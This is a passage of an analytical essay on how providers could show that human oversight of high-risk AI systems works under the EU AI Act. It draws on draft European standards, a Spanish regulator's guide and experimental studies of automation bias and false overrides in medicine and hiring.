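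Three other drafts affect how a provider would verify oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Human oversight is one way to reduce risk, so a limit on the remaining risk can imply how well the overseers must perform.

Suppose that 1,000 well-qualified people apply for jobs and the CV ranker wrongly places 40 of them near the bottom. If recruiters catch a share *d* of these errors (the detection rate), the number of people who still lose their chance is 40 × (1 − *d*). With a detection rate of 25%, that is 30 people, or 3% of the well-qualified applicants. A company that had set its limit at 1% would need a detection rate of at least 75%. A company that had set it at 3% could sell the same system with the same recruiters. (The calculation is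 an illustration and leaves out the good candidates whom recruiters wrongly reject by overriding a correct ranking.)

The draft's clauses on acceptability criteria, testing and risk control determine how hard it would be to justify a limit of 3%, but the free sample gives only their headings and ends within the definitions. Under those definitions, verification needs objective evidence, which may come from a test, an inspection or a document review. Testing in real-world conditions can include a usability study, so a trial with recruiters would count. But a provider could also argue that a document review was enough, unless the testing clauses rule this out. The draft still refers to prEN 18229-1 for transparency and human oversight, which that standard no longer covers.

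The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on recording events for post-market monitoring and for monitoring by the deployer. For remote biometric identification, it adds a clause on the people involved in review. The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. The ability to keep logs is a control, but whether the logs show careful oversight depends on what they record and whether anyone analyses them.

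The most advanced draft is prEN 18286, on quality management, which went to enquiry in October 2025. The logging draft of May 2026 refers to it as a final draft, and the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls it EN 18286, the designation for a finished standard. Once published, the standard would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cited it.

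The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a product meets specified requirements, and validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the product's intended purpose. If the CV company has specified an override button, it can verify that the button works. To validate its oversight measures, it would have to show that a working button, together with anything else it specified, is adequate for recruiters choosing between real applicants.

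For risks to fundamental rights, a note in the same draft says verification "can include" consulting affected people, having independent experts review the system, and testing in real-world conditions whether the measures against a risk are effective. Such testing comes close to a test of oversight, but the wording "can include" does not oblige a provider to do it.

Some companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but it will not create a presumption that they meet Article 17. The European Commission requested a new European standard because it found that ISO/IEC 42001 has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective from the Act. ISO/IEC 42105 deals more directly with human oversight, and a provider could use it when designing oversight measures. However, its title presents it as guidance, and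 the Joint Research Centre says that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

### The Spanish guide

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has already published its full guide on human oversight. The guide came from a Spanish pilot programme in which companies and potential supervisory authorities worked together on compliance. It is not binding, and AESIA says it will update the guide to reflect the Digital Omnibus and the standards as they develop.

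The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, proposes measures and ends with a list of documents that could support the provider's technical documentation. The table shows its measures for the five abilities in paragraph 4, with the documents that best fit each one. The last column applies the distinction between controls and tests, which does not come from AESIA.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Measures proposed by AESIA | Main documents listed | Control or test? |
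|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Information on capacities and limitations, taken from AESIA's transparency guide | Requirements documents; manuals for the system and its monitoring interface | Control |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A "forced error" mode; training | Manuals describing the mode; a description of the governance model, which includes training | The mode allows a test, but the documents are controls |
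| (c) Interpret the output | Explanations that go from the general to the particular, in language suited to the user, with counterfactuals | Manuals on transparency | Control |
| (d) Disregard or override the output | A person approves each output before it takes effect, or can reverse it later | Documents on the chosen level of autonomy and its procedure; manuals | Control |
| (e) Stop the system | A mechanism for immediate deactivation | Manuals describing the mechanism or procedure | Control, though an assessor can try it out |

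A counterfactual, in row (c), explains what would have changed the result, for example that a candidate would have made the top ten with two more years' experience. The measure requires the system to offer counterfactuals but does not require the provider to find out whether recruiters understand them.

For rows (d) and (e), AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. An inspector can easily check that this step exists, but a recruiter approving four hundred rankings in a morning may give each one little thought. AESIA also wants the system to record its proposal and the person's final decision, which would at least show how often recruiters disagree with it.

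The forced-error mode is the guide's most useful proposal. It makes the system produce some wrong outputs, known as seeded errors, in a test environment with data and cases like those it will meet in use. In one of AESIA's examples, a system proposes an inappropriate insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and again in training. The deployer then analyses its staff's answers to judge how well they can oversee the system.

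AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This is sensible for insulin dosing, but staff who know they are taking a test may pay more attention than usual. The guide also does not say how many errors to plant, how many people to test or what share they should catch, which makes it hard to compare results between providers. Nor does it suggest counting correct outputs that people wrongly reject, and without that count, a doctor who marked every proposed dose as wrong would get a perfect score.

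AESIA's list of evidence is weaker still, because all 32 items are requirements documents, manuals, or descriptions of governance and procedures. Twenty come from the provider, 11 from the deployer and one from both. For the forced-error mode, AESIA asks for manuals that describe the function, but not for the results of using it. A company could therefore assemble all 32 documents without knowing whether its overseers notice errors. AESIA recommends evaluating staff after their training, but only to ensure that they have absorbed its content. AESIA could easily correct the omission by adding an item for the test results and the conditions in which the provider or deployer obtained them.

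### Who should decide questions of fundamental rights?

Critics say private organisations should not write these standards, or at least not out of public view, because the standards will affect people's fundamental rights. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an inquiry that September into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in adopting AI standards.

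Corporate Europe Observatory bases its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it recognised an overriding public interest in access to them. The group concludes that the process of drafting these standards must also meet rule-of-law requirements. It argues that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public.

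In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the finished standards. But it maintained that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts or minutes. It also rejected the strict conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that develop AI, whose expertise the committee needs. The Commission pointed to later safeguards. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

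The two sides also disagree about who JTC 21's experts are. The European Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of them. But the survey results are on an internal platform, and the Commission acknowledges that it has no official statistics and that the membership list omits professional affiliations, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's claim. The number of experts is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The Commission notes that the length and cost of the process make it hard for consumer groups, trade unions and similar organisations to contribute, even with EU funding. The European Ombudsman's case was still open in June 2026.

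The Commission's distinction between cited standards and drafts is legally reasonable but less convincing as an answer to the complaint. By the time a standard is cited, the committee has made its main choices, and providers who follow them then benefit from the presumption of conformity. If those choices affect job applicants' rights, the applicants have an interest in knowing who made them and why.

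Technical and political choices overlap in human oversight. The European Commission wants standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but also to avoid interpreting legal requirements. A clause that required recruiters to catch 75% of the CV ranker's errors would meet the first aim but arguably breach the second, because it would decide what "effectively overseen" means. Letting each provider choose the percentage would avoid interpreting the law but leave room for arbitrary choices. On acceptable risk, prEN 18228 leaves the choice to the provider. Its annex on fundamental rights has a section on setting the criteria, but the company that sells the CV ranker would decide how many qualified applicants the system may wrongly exclude.

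## How well do people oversee AI systems when they are tested?

A company that limits how many qualified applicants its CV ranker may exclude must assume that recruiters will catch a certain share of the ranker's errors. Researchers have measured how often people catch such errors, mostly by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The rates are often low, and some experiments suggest that people can also make a good system's results worse.

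Overseers can fail by accepting a wrong output, rejecting a correct one, or overriding in a biased way, as when a recruiter restores rejected candidates mainly if they share the recruiter's nationality. Each failure needs its own measurement, because recruiters who grow more suspicious of an AI system's ranking may catch more of its errors but also reverse more of its correct decisions.

### What researchers knew by 2024

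In 2022, Ben Green published a review of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing*, he found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that oversight improves the results. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, have an official approve its results and then avoid responsibility for the damage.

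Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to Wilson and colleagues, it found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance on tasks where people create something but reduced it on tasks where they decide something, such as ranking CVs or reading mammograms. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

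The better result of the person alone and the AI system alone is a demanding baseline for the two working together. A radiologist who uses the software could do better than she did alone and still do worse than the software. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what Article 14 requires, since oversight is meant to reduce risks. A hospital might accept slightly lower overall accuracy if its radiologists reliably caught the most dangerous mistakes. Researchers have to look separately at the cases the system gets wrong to find out whether they do.

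### Accepting wrong outputs

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail.

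Inexperienced radiologists put 79.7% of the mammograms in the correct category when the suggestion, supposedly from an AI, was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists got 81.3% and 24.8% right, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The figures for wrong suggestions may slightly understate how often radiologists noticed a problem, because someone could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

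More recent trials have used real language models. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

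Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups had consulted ChatGPT.

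These averages probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because both groups received sound advice in the other three cases. The adjusted difference in accuracy for the first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points over all six cases. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, accuracy in those was about 37 points lower. However, the trial was small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the preprint reports on 44.

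Neither study compares wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites one that does, a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below their baseline without AI. Correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

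The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Inexperienced staff may also gain the most from a system, so a hospital may have the most reason to buy one for the doctors who are least able to oversee it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models significantly improved diagnoses of rare blood diseases by less experienced physicians but not by specialists. Biased answers from the models markedly reduced the gain.

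### Rejecting correct outputs

Overseers can also fail to use good advice from an AI system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

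The physicians who could use the model therefore gained little from it, but the scores do not show why. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, while others may have asked poor questions or barely used the model. Only the first group would have wrongly overridden the model. The others might have needed a better interface or more practice.

The mammogram study gives a clearer measure. Any reader who chose a wrong category when the suggested one was correct had wrongly overridden it, so the reported percentages imply a false override rate (the share of correct outputs that overseers wrongly reverse) of between 18% and 20%. The table applies the reported percentages to the last 40 mammograms, assuming that the higher percentages describe the 28 correct suggestions among them.

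| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected, of 12 | Correct suggestions reversed, of 28 | Correct ratings, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.4 | 5.7 | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 3.0 | 5.2 | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 5.5 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
| Suggestions without a reader | 0 | 0 | 28 |

By this count, the inexperienced radiologists made the results worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced ones made them slightly better. However, a radiologist who picks a neighbouring category on the scale also counts as wrong, even if the patient would have received the same treatment. A missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second examination, so a hospital could reasonably accept several mistaken overrides to find one more tumour.

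The calculation can be put in general terms. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. If overseers who catch an error also put it right, they correct a share *e* × *d* of all outputs and spoil a share (1 − *e*) × *f*. The number of correct results rises only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A provider that reports only the detection rate leaves out half of this comparison.

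### Overriding in a biased way

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to the case of the CV ranker. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the person who had lent them the money.

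The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from one of the two versions, with an explanation of how each characteristic had contributed to the grade. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

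The professionals relied little on either system, and they followed the fair one no more often than the generic one. Even when the grades differed by two points, they chose the applicant the system preferred only about 55% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Following the system consistently would have earned most of them significantly more money, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

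But the systems still influenced the choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. They showed no such preference with the fair system, and they discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. Overseers often disagreed with the generic system but still did not prevent its discrimination, so an assessor who looked only at how often recruiters reject the system's advice could mistake frequent disagreement for effective oversight.

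Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals also overrode the fair system in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. Those preferences did affect their choices, but by the same amount with the fair system, with the generic one and without AI. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that AI amplified people's personal biases, or that seeing a fair recommendation made them set those biases aside.

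The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out to be right. Recruiters can hardly learn to spot a ranking's mistakes if they never find out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

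*BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants in another hiring experiment chose equally across groups without AI, but selected a race-biased system's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when it advised them. The 90% appears to be the highest rate, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% average. The gap still shows that reliance can vary widely between hiring experiments, so a provider should not pick the more favourable detection rate and apply it to its own system. In both experiments, biased recommendations changed who was selected even though a person made the final choice.

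The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concluded from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### What reduces over-reliance

Deployers are most likely to choose training as a remedy, because Article 26 requires it. The Pakistani trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may still have helped.

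The evidence on warnings has a similar gap. Gaudeul and colleagues warned the professionals who used the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite this explicit warning, these professionals followed the system as often as others followed the fair one. The warning did not prevent the discrimination, but its effect is unknown because no group used the generic system without it.

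*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a trial of interface features meant to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, saw a traffic light with an accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings from three different language models.

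Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be large or barely noticeable. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped. The score is also an average over six cases, so it combines the errors that physicians caught with the correct advice they accepted.

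The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other language models would probably not share them. In practice, several models could make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, and the light might then be green when the advice is wrong. For a CV ranker, three models trained on similar hiring records could all undervalue the same foreign diploma.

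Laux and Ruschemeier's survey of the psychological literature lists tiredness, workload, task complexity, accountability and interface design among the likely causes of automation bias. This suggests other remedies, such as shorter shifts and fewer files, which are reasonable to try. But a hospital cannot predict from these causes alone how many more errors its radiologists will catch if it shortens a shift by an hour.

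Wilson and colleagues add that designers can choose whether a system gives its suggestion before or after the person has formed an opinion. A radiologist who has to record her opinion before she sees the software's marks may find it easier to disagree with them. The hospital can also use this record of her independent opinion to count how often the software changed her mind and check whether each change was right.

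Expertise has the most consistent effect in these experiments, but it is the hardest remedy to provide. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones. In the meta-analysis, people improved the result where the AI was not already better than they were. Overseers seem to help when they know something the system doesn't. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not have had much of this extra knowledge, because they saw the same applicant characteristics as the models did. In the interviews, professionals said they could judge an applicant's particular situation and soft skills better than a system. They may be right, but recruiters would need more information than the ranker has, such as the full application or a conversation, and time to use it.

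### Loss of skill

Overseers may also lose expertise by using the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to detect polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. It also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is a different task from catching an AI's errors. But an endoscopist who has become worse at finding growths alone will probably miss more of those that the software overlooks. Before the Act existed, the European Parliament warned in an opinion, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that relying on AI can deprive people of opportunities to gain experience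 and refine their skills. If radiologists lose skills this way, a test before the mammography reader is sold would overstate how well they will oversee it two years later.

### How far the results transfer

Most of the trials used written cases, and their participants knew they were in a study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models comes from such cases or from structured tasks, whereas physicians in practice are still gathering information when the advice arrives. A doctor talking to a patient has chances to notice a wrong suggestion that she would not have with a written case, but she may also have a full waiting room and less time to think about it.

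One trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians copied a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did hardly better than chance when they tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation. They also found no significant differences between consultations with and without the chatbot in diagnosis, test ordering, treatment plans or two other areas. This tempers the laboratory results, but physicians who ignored the chatbot would also have written similar notes, and the similarity does not show how many of the chatbot's errors physicians caught.

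It is also unclear how well results from older systems apply to newer ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible concern that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to recognise. Another reason for caution is that, in the meta-analysis, people tended to lower performance where the AI was better than they were. A provider that improves its model should therefore not assume that its old oversight results still hold.

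The experiments also contain far more errors than a deployer would tolerate. Advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and for three of the six cases in each of the two trials with deliberate errors. If a system were instead wrong in 4% of cases and overseers caught a quarter of those errors, they would correct 1% of all outputs. If they also reversed more than one in 96 correct outputs, they would introduce more errors than they corrected. With a false override rate of 18%, like that of the very experienced radiologists, they would introduce errors into about 17% of all outputs.

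This calculation assumes that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They may well catch a smaller share, because someone who finds a mistake every few minutes is constantly reminded to keep checking. The mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions, but a radiologist using a reliable system might see hundreds in a row. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn more generally that findings on oversight may not transfer between contexts, so providers can use the published rates to guide their own tests but not to replace them.

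### Can the law require awareness of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier examine what the law can do about automation bias. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law that explicitly names a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness requirement as only a duty to notify, and they reject that reading because oversight has to be effective. The experiments support their view, since both trained physicians and explicitly warned recruiters followed bad advice.

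On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, evidence that overseers are in fact biased could help show that a provider breached its duty. Such bias is hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely reveals automation bias. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the software also missed, she may have relied on it too much, or she may have overlooked the tumour anyway. Repeating her work as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine the information that overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions. For example, a log showing that a recruiter rejected sixty applicants in four minutes would be useful evidence.

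A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a provider considers its system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The overseer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. If the overseer approves the selection, it is hard to say whether she made a mistake, let alone one that automation bias caused. The right decision is easier to establish in the mammography reader's case, since later examinations often show whether a patient had cancer.

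Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the explicit duty falls on the provider alone, although deployers control causes such as workload. They think Article 26, read together with Article 14, plausibly obliges deployers to address the causes they control, but no court has confirmed this yet.

Because the Act names only this bias, providers may overcorrect. A provider could meet the duty by encouraging overseers to distrust the system, which would harm the deployer and affected people when overseers reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may accept such mistakes to preserve human autonomy. That is a defensible reading, but the mammogram study shows how serious the consequences could be. An applicant loses the same opportunity whether a recruiter wrongly removes them from a correct shortlist or the system wrongly excludes them.

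Awareness may also fail to satisfy data-protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the score decisively determined the final decision, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with both oversight articles and still make automated decisions. If recruiters chose the system's recommended candidate nine times out of ten, an applicant would have a good basis for arguing that the decisions were automated.

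They propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with it. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists, or require a test of the particular oversight arrangement. They say testing could be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators and standards bodies will want to impose its cost for every high-risk system. Testing before sale would partly avoid the problem of proof, because a test can compare many decisions made with correct and incorrect advice, while a court may have only one disputed decision.

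## How can a provider show before sale that oversight works?

Such a test is only one kind of evidence a provider could offer. Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from an auditor working through a checklist to an experiment in which researchers give real overseers a system that makes mistakes and count how many the overseers catch.

### From checklists to experiments

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an assessor can tick off. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are quick and cheap, and two assessors will usually reach the same result. They also expose some serious faults. For example, a CV ranker that offers no way to restore a rejected candidate fails Article 14, however good the recruiters are.

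However, an assessor can tick every item on the list even when the system's overseers miss most of its errors. Adding requirements, for example on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, does not solve this and could continue indefinitely. It is also unclear how often an assessor should repeat the assessment.

In an experiment, overseers use the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right outputs to override. The provider can also compare designs, for example by giving only half the recruiters an explanation of each ranking. An experiment comes much closer to measuring what Article 14 requires. But it takes people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not hold in another workplace. Nobody has settled whether a provider must repeat the experiment after a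 software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it would miss a system that clearly passes the checklist and then fails in use. It seems safer to use the checklist to reject systems that cannot comply, and then test those that pass.

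Existing tools are mostly checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into verification methods and labels each one as a control or a test. The seven methods it lists for human agency and oversight are all controls: manual override, supervisory control, strategic governance, informed consent, user preferences, opting in or out, and audit trails. For technical robustness and safety, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks.

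Oversight can be tested too. Under "supervisory control", an assessor checks whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and the obvious way to check is to have them try. Three of the other methods (consent, preferences and opting out) concern a user's own choices about an AI system and have little to do with whether a recruiter notices a bad ranking. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, so an assessor could add a test to it.

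The Act's structure may partly explain the preference for controls. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, while most require a process or a document. An assessor who works through these requirements one by one will mainly look for processes and documents.

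*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a thorough toolkit for recruitment systems, developed with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, 40 of them on Article 14. Many of the Article 14 questions would be useful to the company selling the CV ranker. They cover what information the overseer gets in each case, what happens when two overseers disagree, whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, and how the system logs overrides.

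None of the 40 questions is about what share of wrong rankings recruiters catch. Two questions on Article 13 come closest, covering how the provider verifies that deployers interpret the output correctly and how it tests this, for example by simulating misuse. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit with users.

They also warn that a provider building on another company's language model may not get the technical information it needs to answer such questions. An oversight test would be much less affected, because it needs only the system's outputs and people to review them.

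### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that she can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A button that does not work, or an objection that everyone ignores, does not count.
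- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it out. This includes being able to keep her attention on the task, which may be impossible if she watches a fleet of self-driving cars and almost nothing ever happens.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

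According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible for what happens. On this view, an employer that gives a recruiter an override button but no time to read the CVs cannot fairly blame her for the errors she misses. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly warns against adding a person to a decision process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

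Of the four conditions, only causal power is easy to inspect, but an experiment tests them all together. If recruiters find and correct the ranker's errors, they evidently met all four, at least on that day and with that workload. If they fail, the overall result does not show why.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to diagnose such failures. To monitor a system, overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability and authority to act, and an action that is feasible in the situation. Suppose recruiters keep missing good applicants with foreign diplomas. The diploma may be missing from the screen or shown on a second page that nobody opens, or recruiters may mistake it for a lesser qualification. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the company can tell them apart by recording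 which pages recruiters open and interviewing them after the test.

### Detecting errors and deciding to override

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse error detection with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal (here, evidence that an output is wrong) from background noise. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on given evidence). Two recruiters may be equally good at judging rankings, but one overrides at the slightest doubt and the other only when she is almost certain. The first will catch more errors but also reverse more correct rankings.

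*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide this difference. Recruiters might be equally accurate with two versions of a screen, but miss more of the AI's errors with one and reverse more of its correct rankings with the other.

In signal detection theory, the detection rate is the hit rate, *H*, and the false override rate is the false-alarm rate, *F*. The basic version assumes that the evidence for wrong outputs and the evidence for correct ones form two bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It equals z(*H*) − z(*F*), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. An overseer with *H* = 60% and *F* = 4% has a sensitivity of 0.25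 + 1.75 = 2.0.

### When oversight reduces the number of errors

The mammogram readings showed that overseers can add more errors than they correct. If *p* is the system's error rate, oversight reduces the total number of errors only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose the CV ranker recommends 1,000 applicants for interview or rejection, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Recruiters catch 60% of the errors (*H*) and reverse 4% of the 950 correct recommendations (*F*). They correct 30 errors but introduce 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 58. With an error rate of 5%, oversight reduces errors only if *H* is more than 19 times *F*, and here it is only 15 times *F*.

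The two kinds of mistake may not matter equally. Suppose that most of the ranker's errors exclude good applicants, while most false overrides give weaker applicants an interview, where the employer can still turn them down. The company might then count a missed error twice as heavily as a false override. The weighted total is 50 × 2 = 100 without oversight and 20 × 2 + 38 = 78 with it, so the same recruiters now improve the result. Because the weights can change the conclusion, the company has to choose and justify them before it sees the data.

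The next table shows what would happen if recruiters with the same sensitivity became more or less willing to override. It assumes the basic version of the theory, which may not fit real recruiters exactly.

| When recruiters override | *H* | *F* | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors added | Errors remaining | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 37% | 1% | 19 | 10 | 41 | 72 |
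| On moderate evidence | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 | 78 |
| At a slight doubt | 80% | 12% | 40 | 114 | 124 | 134 |

The most suspicious recruiters have the highest detection rate but by far the worst result. A company that reported only the detection rate could raise it by encouraging recruiters to distrust the ranker, which is the kind of overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier fear.

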